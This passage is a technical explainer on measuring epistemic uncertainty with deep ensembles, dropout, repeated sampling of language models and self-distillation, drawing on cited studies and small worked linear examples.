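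They wanted this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. If the system has only ever received rewards of zero, all members of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero, even for situations the system has never visited. The members then agree despite having no data on those situations, so nothing prompts the system to explore them. Fixed random networks make such agreement unlikely. In their experiments, this method clearly beat ensembles without a prior.

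The proof that members are posterior samples covers only linear models with Gaussian noise and priors. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) extends it to infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, which behave like linear models around their initial weights. As in the linear case, but with functions in place of weights, a trained member is the sum of a function fixed by the data and whatever training leaves of its random initial function.

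Even so, the members of an ordinary deep ensemble are not posterior samples in this limit. Their initial functions lack the part of the matching prior's variance associated with weights before the last layer. He and colleagues supplied it by adding a fixed random function to each member, and proved that the corrected ensemble's predictions are less confident than those of an ordinary deep ensemble, which is overconfident by comparison.

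These results do not contradict the linear theorem, which Young presents as the same mechanism without the anchoring. The favourable results require a prior that suits the problem and members tied to separate draws from it, while the unfavourable one requires only that α be chosen for other reasons, which is ordinary practice. But most deep ensembles consist of finite-width classifiers, often stopped before they fit the data perfectly. None of the theorems covers these ensembles, so how much their members disagree has to be determined by experiment.

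### Members that agree too much

Averaging members' predictions can remove disagreement without any member having learned anything. Kirsch (2024) showed this with groups of networks in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. For example, four members that predict 95%, 95%, 5% and 5% heads have a disagreement of 0.71 bits. Pairing each 95% member with a 5% member and averaging their predictions creates two larger members that both predict 50%, so the disagreement between them is zero. With random groups, disagreement shrinks gradually as the groups grow, because a larger group's average lies closer to the average over all possible members.

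Kirsch split 24 classifiers of small photographs into groups of one to twelve. On pictures of house numbers, a kind of image they weren't trained on, larger groups disagreed less with each other. Their disagreement also became slightly less useful for distinguishing these pictures from familiar ones.

Kirsch suspects that a large network averages over its many internal units in a similar way. In ensembles of ten networks that classified handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced their disagreement while their accuracy stayed about the same. The reduction was largest on digits but also clear on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. Yet disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks than in the narrower ones. The amount of disagreement had become a poor guide to the networks' ignorance, but it still tended to rank unfamiliar images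 above familiar ones. Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch was reproducing, reported that this ranking became markedly worse for similar networks trained on photographs.

To look for hidden variety, Kirsch took one of the widest networks and searched for ten sets of its weights that each classified the digits well but differed as much as possible. These ten sub-networks recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble. This result fits internal averaging but, as Kirsch concedes, does not prove it. The search rewarded difference directly, so some of the variety may come from the search itself.

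Width alone doesn't explain the loss of disagreement. In the formula that He and colleagues use for infinitely wide networks, each trained member keeps part of its random initial function unless that function was zero. Kirsch also suggests a link with the theory of these networks, in which all starting points supposedly lead to the same function, but this formula gives a different result.

The clearest failure of ensembles so far involves graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, such as points on a road network, by repeatedly combining each item's information with that of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested standard ensembles of these networks on eight datasets. Compared with a single network, five-member ensembles raised the probability assigned to the true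 answers by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression. Earlier work on images found a gain of about 20%. Ten members did no better than five. When the test data came from a different distribution and errors grew, the gain stayed below 3%.

One task was to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, a score that is lower when a method assigns more probability to the true speeds.

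| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Same average and variance predicted everywhere | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 |

The ensemble's speed predictions were more accurate than the constant guess, but it was so overconfident that its score was far worse. Its estimated uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked at points where the speed was known. The Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes speeds vary smoothly along roads, gave higher uncertainty away from the measurements and scored best.

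Different seeds had led the networks to different weights but nearly the same function. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights, the resulting network generally did worse than a single member, as one would expect of separate solutions.

Their explanation is that combining information from neighbours makes predictions smooth across the graph. Consider how far a member's prediction deviates from the ensemble's average at each point. At the training points the deviation is close to zero, because every member fits the known values. If it also changes little between neighbours, it can't become large anywhere that is well connected to the training points. When the members fit the training points exactly, the total variance across the graph is at most

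(ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions, measured by squared differences between neighbours, and E is the least roughness of any function that fits the training points. The number λ is larger when the remaining points are better connected to the training points. Members can disagree strongly only if their predictions are rougher than they need to be to fit the training points, or if some of the remaining points are poorly connected to them.

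This agreement is justified if the true values are as smooth as the networks assume. Otherwise, it is a shared bias. The traffic results suggest that the ensemble was far too certain. The bound cannot fully explain this, because a Bayesian graph network of the same family did better. That network draws its weights at random around one solution, which Vieira and colleagues think spreads its predictions more widely within the bound.

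### Whether disagreement adds anything

Even on images, where ensembles do best, disagreement may add little information to a member's own probabilities. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared disagreement on familiar test photographs with disagreement on shifted ones, which came from other sources or contained artificial blur or fog. Disagreement was higher on the shifted photographs, as earlier studies had found. But when they compared photographs on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the difference shrank to a few percentage points at most and was often not statistically significant. Shifted photographs made the individual members less certain, and disagreement rose with their uncertainty.

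Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of equal overall performance. Both improved on a single small network largely on the same photographs, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and about 0.76 on shifted data. For a second pair of models, the correlations were only 0.62 and 0.61. They conclude that disagreement indicates how much a larger model would improve the prediction. This is compatible with reading disagreement as a sign of what a small network has not learned, but it counts against the view that only an ensemble can provide the benefit.

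Ensembles were also no more robust than single networks. Their accuracy on shifted data was what one would predict for a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data, even when they combined different architectures.

The shifted photographs still belonged to classes the networks had learned, so these results don't show how disagreement behaves on an entirely new kind of input. Abe and colleagues also limit their conclusions to large neural networks. They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions, since a single network that performs equally well is not always easy to train. They warn against trusting disagreement as a measure of uncertainty when nobody can check it against the true answers.

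Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found a similar connection between disagreement and the members' own uncertainty across a wider range of methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They tested twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the entropy formula to split each method's uncertainty into an epistemic and an aleatoric estimate, and compared how the two ranked the images. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means identical rankings.

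Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty and the estimate from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The high correlations therefore come mostly from the methods and the formula rather than from the photographs. An engineer who uses ensemble disagreement to select images for labelling will tend to select ambiguous ones too, even though subtracting the members' average entropy was meant to exclude them.

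Some later work looks for a better source of disagreement than members' initial weights. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between seeds mainly reflects randomness in training. They train each member under a different assumption about how much future data will differ from the training data. One member learns from every example in a batch, while another learns only from the half where its current errors are largest, as if hard cases will become more common. They report that the resulting spread detects unfamiliar inputs better than the spread of a standard deep ensemble. The quality of this spread depends on whether the assumed shifts in the data resemble those that occur.

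The members of such an ensemble still start from separate random weights. In the linear model, if all members of a standard ensemble started from the same w₀, they would all finish at the same v + Pw₀, even if each processed the examples in a different order. They would then agree at (3, 4), where the data do not determine the answer, as well as at (3, 0), where the data do. Disagreement in a standard ensemble can therefore reflect ignorance only if the members are trained independently. Independent training is not sufficient, however, because the graph networks had it and still hardly disagreed.

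## Exact copies and repeated samples of one model

Loading one trained model five times is the cheapest way to get five members. The copies have the same weights and receive the same input, so each outputs the same list of probabilities p. The average of five identical lists is again p, and the disagreement is

I = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p₅)] / 5 = H(p) − H(p) = 0.

The variance between the copies is zero for the same reason. The proof uses nothing about p except that the copies share it, so the result is the same for a well-trained model as for a network with random weights that nobody has trained. If the model outputs 50% for the new coin, the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric, although the uncertainty comes from ignorance. (Rounding can make identical weights give slightly different outputs on different machines, but that reflects the hardware and not the training data.)

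Copies are no more useful under other definitions of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes several definitions that conflict. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to "always heads" and "always tails", its epistemic uncertainty is maximal when measured by disagreement, but close to minimal when measured by how many models remain plausible. Five copies are only one model, so they show no uncertainty by the second measure either. A third definition uses the distance between an input and the training data. A single model can help to estimate this distance, as in the Mahalanobis method, but adding copies of it doesn't improve the estimate.

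### What repeated sampling estimates

Copies of a language model often give different answers, because each copy draws its tokens at random. Ten copies that each answer a question once are equivalent to one copy that answers it ten times. Given the prompt and the weights, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution p. As the number of answers grows, the share of each answer approaches its probability under p, and the entropy of the shares approaches H(p), the entropy of p.

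For generated text, p covers whole sequences of tokens. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) defines its entropy over the tree of all token choices the model could make. Suppose the first token is "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. After "rabbit" the next token is certain, and after "duck" there are two equally likely ones. The first choice contributes 1 bit of entropy, and the second contributes half a bit because it is uncertain only half the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Real trees are far too large for this calculation, so engineers commonly estimate the distribution from many generated texts, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

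Several methods turn the texts into a score. *HACK* (2025) computes the proportion of distinct outputs and states the assumption behind sampling methods, that more diverse outputs mean less certainty. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* averages the similarity between pairs of answers. All these scores estimate a property of p, and none of them uses the correct answer.

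Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.99 and "Canberra" with probability 0.01. About 90% of sets of ten samples (0.99¹⁰) will be unanimous and wrong. If we swap the two probabilities, about 90% of sets will be unanimous and right. Samples from the two models agree equally often, so we can't use agreement to tell which model is right. Only 37% of sets of 100 samples will be unanimous, but the extra samples just give a better estimate of the 0.99.

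*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

How much the answers vary also depends on the sampling temperature, which the engineer chooses. If each answer is a single token, the odds in favour of "Sydney" are 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which lowers the probability of "Sydney" to 0.91, and only 38% of sets of ten answers are then unanimous. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and 99.9% of sets are unanimous. The model's weights and what it has learned about Australia are the same at all three temperatures.

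The disagreement formula should be applied to the probabilities each member predicts, not to answers sampled from them. Treating a sampled answer as a prediction gives one outcome a probability of 100%. The entropy of that prediction is zero, so the formula counts all the variation between answers as disagreement. For example, ten copies of a model that predicts 50% for the familiar coin would draw about five heads and five tails. Using those answers as predictions gives nearly 1 bit of apparent epistemic uncertainty about a coin with thousands of recorded tosses. The copies' probabilities are all 50%, so their disagreement is zero.

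Osband and colleagues, in their work on randomised prior functions, use a coin to distinguish the distribution of outcomes from the distribution of beliefs about the coin's bias. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After one head and one tail, the forecast is 50% heads, and the standard deviation of the belief about the bias is 22 percentage points. After 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails, the forecast is still 50%, but the standard deviation is about one point. Samples drawn from the forecast are about half heads in both cases. They reproduce the distribution of outcomes, so they don't measure the spread of the belief, which an ensemble's disagreement is supposed to estimate.

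### Two labels for one drawing

Unlike a probability for a single outcome, a joint prediction can express this difference, because it assigns probabilities to several outcomes together. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that a network classifies as a rabbit or a duck with 50% probability each. The table shows two joint predictions for how two randomly chosen people would label the drawing.

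| First label | Second label | The drawing is ambiguous | The network lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Rabbit | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rabbit | Duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck | Rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck | Duck | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the drawing is ambiguous, people choose each of the two labels equally often, and the first person's label does not help predict the second's. If the network lacks knowledge, everyone would give the drawing the same label, but the network has not learned which one, so the first person's label is enough to predict the second's.

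The probability that the first label is "rabbit" is the sum of the two rows that begin with "rabbit". That is 0.25 + 0.25 for the ambiguous drawing and 0.50 + 0 for the missing knowledge, or 50% in both cases. The same is true of the second label. Because the single-label predictions are identical, no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Standard training doesn't help, because it scores the network on one label at a time, and 50% is the best available forecast for each label in both cases.

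Exact copies always imply the table for the ambiguous drawing. Two copies that each output 50% draw their labels independently, so both draw "rabbit" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general, the copies' joint prediction is the product p(y₁)p(y₂), whatever the reason for the uncertainty. (A model that reads its first answer before giving a second is a different case, because its input has changed.)

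An ensemble can imply either table. We pick one member at random and draw both labels from its prediction, which gives the joint prediction

P(y₁, y₂) = [p₁(y₁)p₁(y₂) + … + p_M(y₁)p_M(y₂)] / M.

If one member is certain of "rabbit" and the other of "duck", this gives the table for missing knowledge. On the earlier input B, where two members predict 95% and 5% heads, the probability of two heads is (0.95² + 0.05²)/2 = 0.4525. Copies that all predict the average of 50% would give 0.25. The difference of 0.2025 equals the variance between the members on B, because the variance is the average of the squared probabilities minus the square of their average. With two classes, the members' variance therefore measures how strongly one outcome would help to predict a second outcome for the same input. Copies have no variance, so in their joint prediction one outcome doesn't help to predict the other.

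The gap widens with more flips. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024 for the familiar coin and 1/11 for the new coin, if every bias is equally likely beforehand. Copies of a model that outputs 50% give 1/1,024 for both coins.

Osband and colleagues also prove that someone with perfect single-outcome predictions can still make poor decisions. In the smallest version of their example, a person bets on each of the two labels and wins if exactly one bet is correct. Suppose everyone would give the drawing the same label. Betting once on "rabbit" and once on "duck" then always wins, and betting twice on the same animal always loses. If the person assumes the labels are independent, all four combinations of bets seem to win half the time, so the person has no reason to prefer one. Choosing at random wins only half the time.

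In this construction the loss shrinks as the number of labels grows. With ten labels, a random choice earns 0.9 on average, while the best choice earns 1. The theorem shows that such decision problems exist but doesn't show that they are common.

However, accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most √(2d), where d is the expected extra logarithmic loss, in nats, of the joint prediction compared with the correct one. In the two-label example, d is 0.69, so the bound is above 1 and doesn't help, since the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound becomes useful when d is small. Osband and colleagues therefore judge methods, including their own epinet (a small network added to an existing model), by their joint predictions.

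### Dropout and noise in the weights

The proof of zero disagreement no longer applies if we change each copy a little. The best-known way to do this is Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off after training. An engineer runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that this approximates a Bayesian posterior.

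Whether the variance means anything depends on the dropout rate, which is the share of units that are switched off. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a network that adds up K weights and switches each one off with probability r. They assume that training moves all the weights to the same value, the one that minimises the expected squared error. If the training targets have average ȳ, that value is

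w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r).

The number of weights left on follows a binomial distribution with variance Kr(1 − r), so the variance of the output is w²Kr(1 − r). For a large network this is close to

ȳ²r / (K(1 − r)).

The formula contains the dropout rate, the size of the network and the average target, but not the number of training examples or how much their targets vary. Verdoja and Kyrki tested it with 500 weights and two datasets of 3,200 targets. The average target was about 10 in both datasets, but the standard deviation was 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

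| Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured, standard deviation 1 | Measured, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The measured values are somewhat above the formula, especially for the noisier data, and Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the excess to sampling noise. But the dropout rate clearly has the largest effect on the values. By ordinary statistics, the average of 3,200 targets has a variance of about 0.0003 for the first dataset and 0.03 for the second. The dropout estimates show almost none of this hundredfold difference.

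The factor ȳ² also makes the variance depend on the choice of units. If the targets were temperatures averaging 10°C, converting them to kelvins would change the average to 283 and multiply the variance by about 800, although the data would contain the same information. Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in a larger, nonlinear network. When its last layer had a constant term, the network learned a noisy constant function by setting all its weights to zero and storing the constant in that term. Dropout then no longer changed the output, so the variance was zero.

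The 2018 paper on randomised prior functions by Osband and colleagues gives a more general result that holds for any architecture. Duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the average loss that training minimises, or therefore the distribution of dropout predictions. A network trained on ten coin tosses has the same dropout variance as one trained on 10,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads. Osband and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that the variance from a fixed dropout rate doesn't reflect the amount of evidence.

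One reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 training examples and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell too. This answers the simplest form of the objection. Osband and colleagues reply that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but does not guarantee how fast it improves or how close it is to the exact posterior.

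*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts dropout rates when the network makes predictions. The resulting rates don't depend on the starting ones, but the engineer still has to choose how much information dropout may remove. That choice can affect both the size of the uncertainty and how inputs rank by it. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) found that uncertainty scores from separately trained networks correlated less the more the networks' dropout rates differed.

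If we add random noise directly to the weights, we also have to choose which weights to disturb. In the earlier linear model with two weights, the single training input, (1, 0), determines the answer at (3, 0) but not at (3, 4). If we copy the trained model and add independent noise of variance s² to each weight, the copies' variance is 9s² at (3, 0) and 25s² at (3, 4), compared with 0 and 16α² for separately trained members. The noisy copies disagree even where the data determine the answer, and more training examples with the same input would not change this.

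Adding noise to the second weight alone would give variances of 0 and 16s², the same pattern as a real ensemble. But we only know to leave the first weight alone because we know the training input. The trained weights alone don't show which one the data determined. Perturbed copies can therefore represent ignorance if the engineer adds information about the training data, which copying the weights does not provide.

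Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, use no copies but also treat every weight as equally uncertain, as adding equal noise does. They estimate epistemic uncertainty from the squared length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive a predicted probability is to small changes in the weights. For the linear model, the gradient of the prediction is the input, so its squared length is 9 at (3, 0) and 25 at (3, 4). Grünefeld and colleagues chose this approximation because they knew of no other variance-based method that was practical for language models of this size.

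For language models, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* tested a more selective kind of noise, which left the dominant directions of each weight matrix intact and disturbed the rest. Comparing the original model with the noisy copies sometimes helped identify wrong answers, but it helped less overall than comparing it with models from other vendors.

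### Reworded prompts

Rewording a question also changes the probabilities one model produces, because the input changes. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) counts variation between reworded prompts as epistemic uncertainty and variation between repeated answers to one prompt as aleatoric.

If we put the predictions for the different wordings into the disagreement formula, we get the mutual information between the answer and the wording. If a model translates "kichwa" as "head" with 95% probability under one wording and 5% under another, the mutual information is 0.71 bits, as on input B. This is a real warning sign because, if both wordings have the same correct answer, the two predictions can't both be accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula guarantees that the errors are large on average.

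Agreement between wordings is much weaker evidence. The same weights process every wording, so a mistake learned in training can appear under all of them. A model that answers "Sydney" with 99% probability however we phrase the question gets a score of zero. The model may also be right to change its answer, because wordings can differ in meaning more than the engineer intended. The score measures sensitivity to wording, which may be a symptom of ignorance but is not the spread of answers that the training data allow.

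### When entropy accompanies ignorance

Repeated sampling can still help find questions that a model can't answer. If a question has only one correct answer, as with the meaning of "kichwa", none of the uncertainty about it is aleatoric, so all of the model's entropy comes from ignorance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method based on this reasoning, which uses additional queries to remove ambiguity from the question and attributes the remaining uncertainty to the model's ignorance.

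That step requires knowing, from a source other than the samples, that the clarified question has only one answer. A model predicting a fair coin could just as easily produce the same samples.

Entropy also often works as a warning when nobody has checked whether the questions have single answers. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates labelled aleatoric and those labelled epistemic were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human annotators would differ.

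Grünefeld and colleagues found something similar when they predicted whether a language model's final answer was correct from how its uncertainty changed over a chain of reasoning. They class entropy at fixed weights as aleatoric, yet predictions based on it reached an AUROC of up to 0.78, slightly better than those based on their epistemic estimate. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

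Grünefeld and colleagues trained their predictors on answers that they had already marked as right or wrong. The entropy came from a single model, but the marked answers showed how it was related to errors. Without marked answers, an engineer has to assume that relationship. According to *Semantic Energy*, entropy would represent uncertainty accurately if the training data matched the real world and the model had fitted the data without bias. At least one of these conditions fails for the model that answers "Sydney", yet its entropy is only 0.08 bits.

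## How self-distillation changes disagreement

The relationship between the disagreement among several students of one teacher and the teacher's epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs in the transfer set and the number of distillation rounds.

### What a teacher can pass on

Take the coin with the same face on both sides, and a teacher whose training data contained no tosses of it. The teacher's outputs hold no information about which face it is, so a student that learns only from those outputs can't have any either. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, makes this general. Let W be the unknown fact, T the teacher and S the student. If the student depends on W only through the teacher, then

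I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T),

where I is mutual information. The seed doesn't help, because a random number generator has no connection with the coin. The inequality also holds if S stands for a thousand students taken together. (If the choice of transfer inputs reveals something about W, we have to count those inputs along with the teacher on the right-hand side.) Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, likewise point out that self-distillation brings in no new information about the task.

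Many self-distillation methods, including born-again networks, mix true labels into the student's targets, so the student can learn things its teacher did not. For example, if the teacher outputs 50% for everything, its predictions carry no information and the student learns from the labels alone. But if the teacher was trained on the same labels, the student can't learn more than an ordinary new model could learn from them, and only new labels would raise that limit.

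A student can make more accurate predictions than its teacher by using the same information better. Suppose a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher outputs a measurement of it with noise of variance 1. The teacher's expected squared error is 1. A student that outputs half the teacher's figure has an expected squared error of ½. Both figures carry the same information, because doubling the student's gives the teacher's.

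The inequality also limits a real ensemble, so it doesn't settle the claim about disagreement. To disagree on inputs their training data don't cover, the members need information only about which inputs the data cover, not about the answers. Students can get that information from the transfer set.

### A model with two weights

We can work out a small case with the earlier two-weight linear model. The training data consist of one input, (1, 0), with label 1, and the query is (0, 1). All initial weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

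As before, training determines only the first weight, which here becomes 1. The teacher's second weight stays at its initial value, which its random seed set to 0.7, so the teacher predicts 0.7 at the query. The predictions of an ensemble trained on the same example would have a variance of 1 at the query.

Now we train students on the teacher's predictions in three ways.

- The students start from the teacher's weights. They already match the teacher on every input, so the loss and its gradient are zero and training changes nothing. They all predict 0.7 at the query, and their variance is 0, as for any exact copies.
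- The students start from fresh seeds, and the transfer set contains only (1, 0). The teacher's prediction there is 1, the same as the true label, so each student ends up with a first weight of 1 and its own random second weight. Their variance at the query is 1. Nothing distinguishes these students from new members of the ensemble.
- The students start from fresh seeds, and the transfer set contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second input comes with the target 0.7, so every student learns both of the teacher's weights. They all predict 0.7 at the query, and their variance is 0.

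The second case contradicts the broad form of the claim. These students were trained only on one model's predictions, yet they disagree exactly as an ensemble would. This happens because the teacher reproduces the label at (1, 0) and the students are never trained on its prediction at (0, 1).

In the third case, the disagreement disappears without any new information about the query. A teacher trained with a different seed might have predicted −1.2 there, and its students would all have predicted −1.2 too. An engineer who took the zero variance as a sign of knowledge would be relying on a single prediction, copied by every student, that depends on the teacher's random seed.

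### How the transfer set decides where students agree

The students can also agree on a query that isn't in the transfer set. If the transfer set contains (1, 0) and (1, 1), the teacher's targets are 1 and 1.7. Only one pair of weights fits both, so the students again agree on 0.7 at (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) instead of (1, 1) would leave the second weight free.

The general rule for a linear student follows from a theorem in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026). Let w* be the teacher's weights and w₀ the student's initial weights. Training takes the student to

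w₀ + Q(w* − w₀),

where Q keeps the part of a vector that is a combination of transfer inputs. The student thus closes the gap to its teacher only in the directions that the transfer set covers. If the gap is perpendicular to all the transfer inputs, nothing passes from teacher to student.

Rearranging gives Qw* + Pw₀, where P = I − Q keeps the part of a vector that Q removes. All students of one teacher share the first term, and the second depends on each student's own seed. Their variance at a query q is therefore α²‖Pq‖². This is the same formula as for ensemble members, but with the transfer inputs in place of the training inputs. The variance is zero exactly when q is a linear combination of transfer inputs. The theorem covers linear classifiers with a single layer of weights, so it is only a guide for deep networks.

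The students therefore disagree on inputs the transfer set doesn't cover, which may not be the inputs the teacher's data didn't cover. Suppose the transfer set contains only (1, 1). Half the squared length of the query (0, 1) lies outside the direction of (1, 1), so the students' variance there is ½. By symmetry, the variance is also ½ at (1, 0), even though the original label determined the answer only at (1, 0).

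If the transfer set is the teacher's own training set, the students are trained to agree only on inputs the teacher was trained on. But when engineers add unlabelled inputs to make the students match the teacher more closely, they also remove disagreement between the students, including on unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement was supposed to signal uncertainty.

Outside linear models, an exact statement comes from reusing Krogh and Vedelsby's formula with the teacher's prediction t in place of the true value. If the students predict s₁, …, s_M with average s̄, then

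average of (s_m − s̄)² = average of (s_m − t)² − (s̄ − t)².

The students' disagreement is at most their average squared error in imitating the teacher, whatever the architecture. So if they imitate the teacher well on some input, they can't disagree much there, even if the teacher is wrong. Disagreement means that some students failed to copy the teacher, which may happen even on an input the teacher learned perfectly.

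For classifiers, *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) measures imitation by the transfer risk, the probability that the student and teacher assign different classes to a random input. Two students of the same teacher that each have a transfer risk of 1% can differ from each other on at most 2% of inputs. If the teacher is wrong on 30% of inputs, both students repeat its mistake on at least 28%, and comparing the students can't reveal those mistakes because their predictions agree.

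### Repeated rounds

Engineers can also distil each member of an ensemble separately, so that each student has its own teacher. The students then inherit differences between the teachers. Mobahi and colleagues studied a setting where it is easy to calculate how much of those differences survives, although they were interested in accuracy rather than disagreement.

The setting is kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to noisy points by minimising the squared error plus a penalty for rough curves. We can split the values at the training points into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue d. A slow rise and fall across the points has a large d, which makes it cheap to fit, and values that jump up and down between neighbours have a small d. If the targets contain a pattern with strength z, the fitted curve contains it with the strength a that minimises

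(a − z)² + c·a²/d,

where c sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = z·d/(d + c). Self-distillation uses the fitted values as the next round's targets, so each round multiplies the pattern by d/(d + c) again.

*Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) analyses the version in which c stays fixed. The fit is linear in the targets, so the difference between two teachers shrinks by the same factor as the predictions. With c = 1, three further rounds leave 73% (0.9³) of the difference in a pattern with d = 9 and 12.5% (0.5³) in a pattern with d = 1.

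Self-distillation removes differences fastest in the patterns that the data have narrowed down least. This follows from a Bayesian reading of kernel ridge regression, which gives the average prediction of a model in which each pattern's strength has a prior variance of d and the labels have noise of variance c. After the model is fitted to the data, a share c/(d + c) of the prior variance remains. The shrinkage factor is 1 minus this share, or d/(d + c), so differences shrink faster in patterns where more of the variance remains.

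| Eigenvalue d | Prior variance the data leave | Difference left after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1/9 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | about 0 |

The shares are relative to the prior. In absolute terms, the pattern with d = 9 keeps more variance than the one with d = 1 (0.9 against 0.5) because it started with nine times as much. Suppose the original members are exact posterior samples, so these variances are correct. After each member goes through three rounds of self-distillation, the variances fall to 0.48 and 0.008. The correct values are still 0.9 and 0.5, since no new labels have arrived. The spread is now too small in both patterns, and the ratio of the two variances has risen from about 2 to about 60.

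A single fit with a larger penalty can't produce such a lopsided result. However large c is, one fit shrinks the pattern with d = 1 at most nine times as much as the one with d = 9. With repeated rounds, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.8 per round, without limit. Mobahi and colleagues describe this as progressively reducing the number of patterns the model can use.

In the paper's version, the engineer holds the allowed training error constant instead of c, so the penalty changes from round to round. The patterns with small eigenvalues still shrink fastest. Eventually the targets become so small that predicting zero everywhere is within the allowed error, and the model does so from then on. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, this happened after the original fit and three rounds of self-distillation. If every member of an ensemble had gone through this, they would all predict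 zero regardless of the data, so they would not disagree at all.

Self-distillation reduces disagreement by repeatedly applying a penalty to the model's own output. Without a penalty, the fitted curve passes exactly through its targets, so every round trains on the same targets and produces the same model.

Kernel regression has no random initial weights, so two students of the same teacher would be identical. Neural networks that start each round from a fresh seed can also differ because of their initial weights. In the linear model above, the term Pw₀ takes new random values in every round, while differences inherited from the teachers can only persist or shrink. After many rounds, most of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from the latest seeds. Very wide networks behave much like kernel regression. When Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly distilled ordinary image classifiers,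 accuracy rose and later fell, as predicted.

### Mixing in true labels

Borup and Andersen show that mixing the true labels into each round's targets prevents the collapse to zero. If the true labels have weight α and the previous predictions have weight 1 − α, then for any α above zero, repeated rounds converge to an ordinary ridge fit on the true labels, with the penalty raised from c to c/α. With c = 1 and α = 0.25, the limit keeps 69% of the labels' pattern with d = 9 and 20% of the pattern with d = 1.

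Mixing in the true labels does not preserve disagreement if all members use the same labels, because the labels cancel when we subtract one member's predictions from another's. Each round, the difference is multiplied by (1 − α)·d/(d + c), so it shrinks faster than it would without labels. In the same example, three rounds leave 31% of a difference where d = 9 and 5% where d = 1. With labels, the members all converge to the same useful prediction instead of to zero.

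Like the earlier agreement, this agreement does not come from new knowledge, because the labels are the same ones the teachers used. The members agree because the penalised problem has a single solution, and repeated rounds remove whatever made them differ.

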